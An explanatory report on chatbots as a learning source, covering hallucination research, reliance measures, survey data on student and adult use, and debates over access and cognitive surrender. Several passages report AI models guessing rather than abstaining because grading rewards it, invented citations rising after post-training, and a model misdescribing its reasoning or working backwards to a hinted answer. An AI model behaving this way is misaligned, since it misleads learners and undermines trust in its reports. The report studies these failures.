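# AI chatbots as a default source for learning, and the risk of unreliable explanations

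## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what it means to rely on one

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed or spoken questions using a large language model. This is a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers fit to a vast collection of writing. Many students and other adults now ask a chatbot before they open a textbook or a search engine, and some consult nothing else. The answers usually read well even when they are wrong, and researchers disagree about how serious that is.

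Some of the disagreement arises because people conflate using a chatbot, trusting it, and learning from it. A person can use a chatbot without trusting it by checking its replies. A student can also trust a chatbot without learning from it, for example by copying out a correct solution that they have good reason to believe but still being unable to do the next problem.

### From a question to an answer

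A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" nearly all the probability. The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Because this choice usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

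*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the two stages in which developers build such a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and so absorbs a great deal of knowledge along with any errors and outdated claims in the text. In post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and be helpful, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Neither stage gives the model a store of verified facts to look up.

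Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning or intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then linked it to Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was combining two facts rather than repeating a memorised sentence.

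### Why fluent text can be false

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Their account of the first stage begins by distinguishing knowledge that follows patterns from knowledge that doesn't. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model cannot infer it if it appears in only one obituary or nowhere. The model can still produce a sentence stating a birthday, because the training text contains many such sentences. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

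The argument has a mathematical form. Imagine a sorter that receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and has to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from two correction terms that are small in the cases they have in mind,

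error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

For birthdays absent from the training text, sorting is no better than guessing, with an error rate near 50%, so the inequality implies that the model will get nearly all of them wrong. A related rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when every sentence in the training text is true.

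It does not make hallucination unavoidable. One of the correction terms is small only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its chance of being right. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would violate that condition, but it would never state a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger claim, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But that proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, so it would seem to include refusals to answer, which are very different from confident falsehoods for someone trying to learn.

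Post-training could therefore teach a model to say that it does not know instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were graded this way. Many students guess on exams without negative marking for the same reason.

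OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how ranking models by accuracy alone can hide how often they are wrong. On a set of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22%, so the older model would rank slightly higher. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, against 26% for the newer model. The older model declined to answer only 1% of the time, while the newer one declined 52% of the time.

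*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the research, proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. Suppose a wrong answer loses three points, a right answer gains one and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.75. A model that takes this scoring into account would answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right and otherwise abstain.

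The mathematics of pretraining is better established than the claim about incentives, which concerns how real companies train and select their models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared openly available models before and after post-training on 900 questions and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. We would expect such a rise if the claim about incentives were true. But Naboulsi had also predicted a steeper rise where inventing a source was most tempting, and did not find one. Simple obedience to a request for sources could explain the results, and Naboulsi did not vary the reward itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did vary it, and found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.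 Rewards can evidently change how often a model guesses, but this does not establish that ordinary rewards are the main reason chatbots guess today.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default to answer factual questions, and that a signal for familiar names switched this default off. This worked properly for the basketball player Michael Jordan, but the signal could also activate for a name the model recognized without having learned anything else about the person. The model then made up an answer. If other models work similarly, they may be more likely to make things up about half-familiar subjects than about wholly obscure ones.

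### What search, longer working and larger models add

Grounding means basing an answer on documents or web pages retrieved for the question. The program runs a search and adds the text it finds to the user's question before the model writes its answer. This helps most with events more recent than the model's training text and with obscure facts, such as a person's birthday. It also gives the reader links to follow. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT has search available by default but can fail to read a relevant site, for instance because of a paywall.

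Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval does not remove the pressure to guess when the search turns up nothing decisive. It also does little to prevent arithmetic errors, and the model can find the wrong document or misread the right one. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues' finding that commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering, still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time.

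Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate work a model does before it answers. The model generates this work token by token, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. This can help with tasks such as counting letters. A model receives the word DEEPSEEK as a few chunks rather than eight letters, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that generates intermediate steps, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Intermediate steps cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

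Each token takes computation, which costs money. Larger models need more computation per token, and working through a problem at length produces more tokens. Companies therefore run several model tiers, or levels of quality, so that they can answer simple or unpaid questions cheaply and keep the expensive models for harder or paid work. The default model, which answers when the user doesn't choose one, may come from any tier.

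A smaller model has less room for rare facts and difficult reasoning, but it can learn grammar and tone nearly as well as a large one because they are regular patterns. Readers can therefore infer little from good prose about the size of the model that wrote it. A small model also doesn't have to be overconfident. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, where a model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

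### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude that people can report in a survey, whereas reliance is what they do when they accept or reject an answer. Since the answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI answer wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

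Each row of the table yields one rate:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Take 100 invented answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and four invented users.

| User | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
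| Rejects everything | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 16 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| Checks doubtful answers | 8 | 8 | 10% | 40% |

The user who accepts every answer has an under-reliance rate of 0% and an over-reliance rate of 100%, however good the model is. For each of the first three users, the two rates add up to 100%, as they always do when acceptance doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In that case, someone who accepts a share *a* of all answers accepts *a* of the wrong ones and rejects 1 − *a* of the right ones. Only the fourth user, whose rates add up to 50%, is telling right answers from wrong ones.

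Multiplying a person's over-reliance rate by the model's error rate gives the share of all answers that are false but accepted. The fourth user accepts 40% of the 20 false answers in every 100, which is 8. If a better model got 95 of every 100 answers right, the user who accepts everything would still have an over-reliance rate of 100% but would accept 5 false answers instead of 20.

### Right answers with faulty explanations

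The table treats each answer as either right or wrong, but a student who asks for help with a problem receives both a result and an explanation. A wrong date or a wrong root of an equation is an error of fact. A chatbot can also give a correct result with steps that do not establish it, which is a different kind of failure.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied this second failure in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In their simplest example, a model solving a quadratic equation can derive the roots with the formula, or it can try numbers until some fit and present those. They count a solution as faulty when it replaces the step the problem was meant to exercise with a guess, or with a pattern seen in a few cases. They accept unusual methods, and they accept trying candidates when the search covers every possibility. They found the fault in 2.2% of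 solutions to easy textbook problems and 28.3% at Olympiad level, so a student doing routine homework should meet it far less often than one attempting competition problems.

Tutoring adds chances for error because a dialogue contains many statements besides the final answer. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) tested several ChatGPT models, all now old, on college algebra. The models got the final answer right on 85.5% of problems, but when evaluators posed as students and asked for guidance, only 56.6% of the conversations were free of mistakes.

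The coherence of an explanation is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is correct. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that had to explain their answers to a graduate economics exam gave coherent explanations 86% of the time and correct reasoning 58% of the time. An explanation may also misdescribe how the model got its result. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked, it said it had carried the one. This mismatch doesn't harm a learner, because carrying the one is a valid method. But when given a hint about the answer to a harder problem, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer. A student who writes "I think it's 12, can you show me why?" gives the model such a hint.

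A wrong fact and a faulty method that yields a correct answer can both leave a learner worse off, but the faulty method is harder to catch. A student can catch a wrong date by looking it up. If the answer key matches the student's result, though, the student may take this as proof that the method was sound.

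## How many people turn to chatbots first, and for what

People who call chatbots a "default source of truth" may mean that users ask a chatbot before looking anywhere else, that they look nowhere else, or that they side with the chatbot when it disagrees with a textbook, a teacher or their own working.

A person can turn to a chatbot first without treating it as the final authority. Zhou Yuzhi, who studies Chinese literature in Xi'an, described her habits to *China Youth Daily* in a report by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* ("Over 90% of surveyed students treat AI as an all-round study companion"). Before a class on an unfamiliar theory, she has an AI tool break the concepts down, then goes through the textbook to fill the gaps. When she was studying classical Chinese, the tool gave an explanation that confused the uses of two kinds of function word and contradicted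 the textbook. She treated the textbook as the final authority and knew that memorising the tool's explanation would have lost her marks. A student who solves a problem unaided and then asks a chatbot whether the answer is right may be using it as the final authority but not as a first resort.

Using a chatbot as a first resort is the least worrying of the three, because anyone who then checks a second source has a chance of catching a mistake. Most surveys don't distinguish between these uses. They record whether people use AI, how often, and for which tasks.

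### Students

The highest figures come from universities. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. It found that 95% had used AI that academic year. But the question covered AI used for any purpose, and its examples included Grammarly, Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions, so a student could be counted in the 95% without ever having used a chatbot. Only 56% said they had generated text with a tool such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year earlier.

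Another question in the same poll is a better guide. It asked students how they had ever used generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, when preparing assessed work. Overall, 94% had used them in some way. The most common use was having concepts explained, at 61%, up from 36% in the 2024 edition. So most of these students have used a chatbot as at least one source of explanations, though some may have done so only once.

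American surveys of regular use report lower numbers. For *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 students working towards associate or bachelor's degrees between 2 and 31 October 2025. Of these students, 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. Gallup recruited them from an opt-in online panel, which may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

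A newer survey suggests that British and American students give quite similar answers when the questions are more alike. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,003 students at four-year US colleges through a commercial student panel. Dartmouth (2026), the college that funded the work, reports that this part of the work ran from 10 to 23 September 2026 and that 61% of the students use AI to explain difficult concepts.

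Younger students use chatbots less, but the gap is closing. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) presents December 2025 results from the American Youth Panel, which the US research organisation RAND uses to track people aged 12 to 29. The survey had 1,214 respondents (MeriTalk SLG, 2026). The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, 2026). According to K-12 Dive, it rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers. Use among college students hardly changed.

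Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, along with their parents, from 25 September to 9 October 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Of the teens, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork. For school, 48% had used one to research a topic, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit their own writing. Asking a chatbot to explain a topic is probably more likely to leave a teenager believing something false than asking it for help with commas.

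The questions about homework also don't show whether students want an explanation or just the answer. Education Week (2026) drew on two other surveys of American teens, one of 3,000 by the nonprofit Britebound in October and November 2025 and one of 1,017 by Common Sense Media from 30 April to 14 May 2026. The first finding it highlighted for teachers was that teens use AI to get direct answers to homework.

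### Adults

Chatbot use is less common among adults as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, in which 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The actual growth was probably larger, because the two surveys worded the question differently. The earlier one asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped, while the newer one asked whether they ever use one.

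Twenty-four percent of adults used a chatbot daily, but roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never used one. Searching for information was the most common purpose Pew asked about, and 86% of users, or 42% of all adults, had used a chatbot for it. One in five adults had used a chatbot for medical advice.

News is an exception, and the measured share of people who get it from chatbots depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew asked adults in February whether they ever used chatbots to get news, 13% said yes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from 24 to 30 August 2026 that instead asked how often they did so. In that survey, 3% answered often, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely, for a total of 35%. Growth in use can't explain most of the difference, since the same scale had already produced 25% in 2025. Apparently, many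 people who occasionally get news from a chatbot don't think of themselves as using it for news, and the same could be true of learning.

OpenAI reports one billion weekly users worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are trying to learn something. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of real messages by purpose, so its results don't depend on people's memories. The team included OpenAI staff and academic economists, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published the study. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Another 24% sought information by mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so the tutoring share leaves out most schoolchildren. The messages also don't show whether users looked somewhere else before or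 after asking ChatGPT.

### Answers that people did not ask a chatbot for

Search engines such as Google and Bing now often place a short AI-written answer above the usual links. This is essentially a chatbot answer based on web pages, though the reader did not choose to use a chatbot.

In Pew's August survey, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

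In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults ever read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries but say they don't use chatbots. The true share is probably higher, because some chatbot users presumably skip the summaries.

AI summaries in search results make it harder to say which source people turn to first. Someone who types a question into a search engine may reasonably think of this as looking it up on the web, and would say so in a survey. But if they read only the summary, a language model was the first and only source they consulted. Neither of Pew's figures measures how often this happens.

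### First resort, only resort or final authority

A few surveys do contain a question that comes close to one of the three senses.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese college students | Habitually relying on AI when they meet a problem, and not wanting to work it out themselves | 49% | First resort |
| Haner, US adults | Preferring chatbots to other ways of getting news | 1% | First resort |
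| Stephenson and Armstrong, UK undergraduates | Mostly using AI and rarely using traditional sources | 8% | Only resort |
| McClain and colleagues, US teens | Doing all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 10% | Only resort |
| Gallup, US college students | Using AI daily or weekly to check answers on assignments | 60% | Final authority |

The British question is the most useful of these. Stephenson and Armstrong asked students how they typically combine AI with traditional sources, meaning anything that doesn't involve AI, such as webpages, textbooks and lecture notes. They found that 37% leaned towards AI, including the 8% in the table, 34% leaned towards traditional sources, and 29% used both equally. If most students relied only on chatbots, we would expect the 8% to be far larger.

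But the question measures how much students use each source, not which they turn to first. A student who starts every topic by asking ChatGPT and then spends three hours with the textbook would say they use traditional sources more. The question also covers a student's overall habits rather than what they do each time they look something up. A student who uses both equally over a term could still get half of their answers from a chatbot alone and never check them.

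The two kinds of source are also hard to separate. Among the British students, 53% used AI weekly to discover and understand traditional sources, and another 18% did so daily. A student who reads a chatbot's summary of a journal article has consulted the article only indirectly. If the summary is wrong, the student may end up with a false belief and a citation that seems to support it.

Of the figures from these surveys, the Chinese one comes closest to measuring how many students turn to AI first. It comes from a questionnaire with 1,032 valid replies, published in July 2026, and 98.6% of the students had used AI in their studies. The statement about habit combines two admissions, so a student who always asks AI first but is happy to work through the problem afterwards might not have selected it. The paper also presented the statement as a harm of long-term use. Both features would tend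 to lower the number. On the other hand, students interested in AI may have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

The 10% figure for American teens is at best a rough sign of dependence, because "with a chatbot's help" could cover anything from copying an essay to tidying one up. Another 21% did some of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 23% did a little, and 45% did none.

Gallup's figure helps show whether students treat AI as the final authority, because a student who asks AI to check an answer is using it in place of an answer key or a teacher. The 60% can't be a share of all students, since only 57% use AI for coursework weekly, so it presumably refers to those who already use it. Asking for a check is also not the same as deferring to the result. The figure includes both students who change their answer when the chatbot disagrees and students who go back over their working.

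Chatbots are an ordinary source for most students, and quite possibly the first for many. Perhaps one in ten use them as their main source, with little else alongside. It is much harder to say whether students treat them as a final authority, because no survey here asked people what they do when a chatbot contradicts another source. "Default source of truth" suggests an ordinary source, a main source and a final authority, but the evidence supports only the first of these with any confidence.

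### Use has grown, but what about trust?

Americans are using chatbots more while remaining wary of AI. In Pew's February survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while only 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. The pattern is clearest among adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older people do and are also more likely to expect harm. In RAND's December survey, 67% of students said using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

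These questions are about AI's effects, not whether its answers are true, so they don't show that people use chatbots without trusting them. Someone can worry that AI will destroy jobs and still believe what ChatGPT tells them about photosynthesis.

Gottfried and colleagues asked only people who don't use chatbots about accuracy. Of these non-users, 45% said distrust of the information was a major reason for not using chatbots, and another 30% said it was a minor one. The closest question for users was whether chatbots help or hurt how informed they are, and 58% said they help while 10% said they hurt. This fairly favourable view suggests that distrust of the answers is concentrated among non-users.

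Teenagers are more favourable still, at least about teaching. McClain and colleagues asked teens whether today's AI would teach a skill better or worse than people who do so for a living, and 34% said better while 26% said worse. Teaching was the only one of the survey's six jobs where teens favoured AI by a clear margin. They expected it to do worse than people at driving, diagnosing illness and hiring. Teens thus seem most willing to trust AI with the kind of task this report covers.

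British students have become less worried about AI errors. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked what makes students less likely to use AI, 35% chose false results or hallucinations, down from 51% a year before. Students may be responding sensibly to better models, or they may have become complacent, with their worry falling faster than the models have improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often the answers those students received were wrong.

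Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. Among the Chinese students, 57% said they had run into AI answers that were wrong or out of date. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes encounter information they think is inaccurate. About 35% of American adults ever get news this way, so that is roughly one adult in five.

Both numbers measure how many people noticed a mistake, or thought they did, so neither is an error rate. They leave out the mistakes nobody notices, which matter most for a learner. A reader who checks every answer against another source would report more errors than a careless reader who received the same answers. A high number might therefore mean that chatbots are often wrong, that users are alert, or both.

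### How far to believe what people report

Students have reason to understate some uses of AI. In Gallup's survey, 42% said their school discourages AI and 11% said their school prohibits it. Parents also tend to underestimate their children's use. In Pew's teen survey, about half of the parents thought their child used chatbots, while 64% of the teens said they did.

Dartmouth's survey gives a sense of how large the understatement might be. Among US college students, 11% said they use AI to find answers to problem sets, but 49% thought their peers do. For copying and pasting AI text with little editing, the figures were 8% and 50%. These gaps don't prove that students are lying. If one student in nine gets answers this way, nearly everyone could know somebody who does, and classmates who cheat tend to be more memorable than those who don't. The real share could be anywhere between the two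 figures, including close to the lower one.

Students have less reason to hide asking a chatbot for an explanation, because most regard it as legitimate. In the HEPI poll, 58% considered it acceptable for assessed work and 61% had done it. The figures for seeking explanations are therefore likely to be more accurate than those for copying answers.

People's statements about how much they trust chatbots are harder to use, even when honest, because they may not match what people do. A student may say that chatbots are unreliable but accept an explanation because it reads well and the assignment is due, while another who expresses great confidence in them may look up every date. Calculating how often either student relies on chatbots too much would require knowing which answers were wrong and what the student did with each one, which a questionnaire about general habits doesn't record.

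## Four views of the risk

Most students now use chatbots, which could leave them better or worse off. Companies, teachers and researchers tend to emphasise one of four points. Some stress access, because a chatbot can explain things to people who would otherwise get a poor explanation or none. Others worry that people trust fluent answers more than their accuracy justifies. A third view is that people who don't pay get weaker answers without knowing it, and a fourth is that even correct answers weaken learning when they replace thinking. All four could be true at once, and many people hold more than one.

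### Access to an explanation

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), a back-to-school report, argues that time and attention have always limited learning. Students wait for the next class, teachers divide their attention among dozens of students, and parents and tutors may be busy when a question comes up. A chatbot can explain a difficult step straight away.

Cost also limits who gets help. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* cites the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 finding that students with a private tutor far outperformed those in ordinary classrooms. Most families can't afford a tutor, and the World Bank's staff think generative AI could make something similar affordable. A teacher in Newark, New Jersey, told the Gates Foundation that some children have well-travelled relatives who bring learning to life, and that an AI tutor can offer the others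 a version of this. In *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025), teachers from around the world made a similar case for students who lack learning resources such as workbooks.

The argument assumes that the learner would otherwise have something worse, and that the chatbot is right often enough to improve on it. Its supporters add that the answers keep getting better, even for people who don't pay. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced GPT-5.6 Luna as the new default model for free users, gives some evidence. In an internal test on finance, medicine and law, responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. The company wrote that "access shapes opportunity," and a year earlier it had argued that people should treat access to AI as a basic right.

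The 62% is a relative figure. It could describe a fall from 50 flawed responses in every 100 to 19, or from 5 to about 2, and the risk to someone who never checks would be very different in each case. The test also covered professional subjects rather than school ones. What learners would have without a chatbot varies too. The case for access is strongest for a student in a crowded class with few books and no tutor, and weaker for one who has a good textbook and asks ChatGPT because it is quicker.

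Sal Khan, founder of the nonprofit Khan Academy, is perhaps the best-known advocate of AI tutoring. According to the Miami Herald, he promised every student on the planet a personal AI tutor in a 2023 TED talk. Three years later, he conceded in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the first version of Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, had not changed learning as much as many people had hoped. But he still opposed banning AI in schools. He argued that families with money will find excellent tutoring at home whatever schools do, so a ban would mainly take help away from students with few alternatives.

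Khan, however, is defending a tutor with restrictions. Khanmigo prompts students to explain their thinking, and its designers tried to stop it from simply giving answers, which an ordinary chatbot will usually do on request. We could therefore infer little about ChatGPT from evidence that Khanmigo helps. Yet Prothero (2026) reports in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* that general chatbots are far more popular among middle and high school students than tutoring tools. OpenAI itself recommends that schoolchildren get AI support in teacher-guided activities, but students do much of their homework with no teacher present.

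### Belief that accuracy has not earned

People can get more explanations and still end up believing many false ones. Psychologists often distinguish between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds System 3, the reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. Normally, a sense that something doesn't fit prompts people to slow down and think. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, which weakens this signal. People may then adopt the chatbot's judgement as their own without having made one themselves, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

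They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. On their account, people offload tasks strategically and remain in charge of the reasoning. A student who asks a chatbot to do a multiplication in the middle of a physics problem is offloading the arithmetic, and may still notice an impossible answer, such as a car travelling faster than light. A student who pastes in the whole problem and copies down the reply has surrendered the reasoning as well.

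Surrender also differs from over-reliance, which concerns only wrong answers. Someone who adopts every answer without thinking has surrendered even if all the answers are right. They avoid false beliefs only because the chatbot made no mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved somewhat like this, doing better than people without AI when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

Worries about trusting machines too much are older than chatbots. Shaw and Nave build on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, including work by Mosier and Skitka from 1996. Chatbots add to the problem by writing fluently. Clear writing about photosynthesis is some evidence that a person understands it, but much weaker evidence that a language model does, since even small models write well. Readers who judge explanations by their clarity may therefore do badly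 with chatbots, even if the same habit works tolerably well with textbooks.

People don't always defer to machines, though. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. The two findings are compatible, because people have to notice a mistake before it can put them off. A student may become more careful after catching ChatGPT inventing a date, but has no reason to if they believe the date.

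Shaw and Nave treat surrender as a challenge for designers and educators, who could use feedback, incentives and signs of uncertainty to get people thinking when it matters. They say they are not sounding an alarm, and they don't conclude that people should avoid AI. Their view is compatible with wanting wide access, but it implies that we need evidence of more than a falling error rate, because the harm also depends on what people do with the errors that remain.

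### Weaker answers for people who don't pay

Two students who both say they asked ChatGPT may have received answers from different models. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, made this its main complaint in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, its article on the August announcement. It added in the headline that OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model.

OpenAI objected that it was "not accurate" to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience, because Luna was better than the model it replaced. The Decoder's author accepted that free answers had improved but still maintained that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models. Many didn't realise this, the author wrote, because they assumed that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT." A new button lets free users give Luna more time on a hard question, but it doesn't switch them to a stronger model.

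Both sides are right, because OpenAI compared the new free model with the old one, while The Decoder compared the free model with the paid one. The improvement over time matters more if we are worried about how many false things students believe, but the gap between the tiers matters more if the concern is poorer students falling behind richer ones. That gap can widen even while free answers improve.

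OpenAI's own figures suggest that the gap is modest for factual questions. For every 100 flawed responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, we would expect 32 from Sol, the model for subscribers, and 38 from Luna, the free model, so free users would meet them about a fifth more often. The Decoder's author found the difference hard to miss, and mentions a case in which GPT-5.5 Instant got a data analysis completely wrong compared with a larger reasoning model. One case can't establish a rate, but the gap is plausibly wider for long chains of reasoning than for facts a model can look up.

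Some educators had raised the issue earlier. In *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, which is about ChatGPT and statistics exams despite its title, McGee and Sadler (2025) argue that AI tutoring can narrow gaps between students only if the free and paid versions are equally accurate. On a 16-question graduate exam, GPT-4 scored 82, while the free model GPT-3.5 scored 41 and its replacement, GPT-4o-mini, scored 72. These models are now obsolete, but the results offer some support to both sides, since the better free model shrank the gap from 41 points to 10 without closing it.

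McGee and Sadler's condition is probably too strict. A wealthy student who already has a human tutor may gain little from even the best chatbot, while a student with no other help may gain a lot from a mediocre one. The gap between the two students could then shrink even though the wealthy student's chatbot is more accurate.

If free models give poor explanations, the problem affects most students, including many who could afford a subscription. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College, a selective US institution, found that only 11.4% of students who used AI paid for any AI service, and it cites a figure of 29.7% for Harvard. For disadvantaged students, though, *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (2025) warns that premium plans can be out of reach.

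We know less about whether free users notice the difference in quality. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 57% of students agreed that universities should ensure equal access to generative AI, and 12% disagreed. The paper takes this as a sign that students recognise a two-tier system, but someone can favour equal access on principle without noticing any difference in quality. Noticing matters because a free user who knew the model was weak at long problems could check those answers or ask a teacher instead.

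*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on an online workshop about assessment in computing courses, raises a further problem. Some teachers now grade evidence of how students did their work as well as the result. If a better tool makes convincing evidence easier to produce, the grade partly measures what the student could afford, and the teacher can't tell how much. Participants also sympathised with students who decline to use AI for ethical, environmental or privacy reasons and may get worse results.

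*FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that drafts explanations with a cheap model, criticises and revises them, and sends only selected questions to a premium model. The system achieved 97.1% of the premium model's teaching quality on a rating scale while cutting costs by 71.6%. These ratings don't measure how much students learn, but the result suggests that companies could fairly cheaply narrow the gap between people who have the most expensive model and those who don't.

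### Correct answers that replace thinking

Some education researchers would still be worried even if every student had the best model and it never made a mistake. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's American Youth Panel, told Prothero that she is concerned about students using AI for "first-draft thinking." A student with a blank page, or a maths problem that has no steps yet, must draw on what they already know to find a way to begin. A chatbot may explain the approach very well, but the student no longer has to find the first step.

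On this view, students are harmed by getting an explanation before they have tried the problem themselves, so a better explanation doesn't protect them. The argument holds only if the effort of starting builds skill and students who skip it don't make up for it elsewhere. It applies most clearly to people who are trying to learn a skill. An adult who asks what a clause in a lease means may lose nothing by not working it out alone. Struggle also isn't always useful, since a student who has been stuck for an hour may learn more from a hint than from a second hour of trying.

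Many students share Schwartz's concern. In Schwartz and Diliberti's December survey, 67% said that AI harms critical thinking, up from 54% ten months earlier. Prothero reports that the figure rose from 48% to 68% among middle schoolers and from 55% to 65% among high schoolers. It reached 70% among college students.

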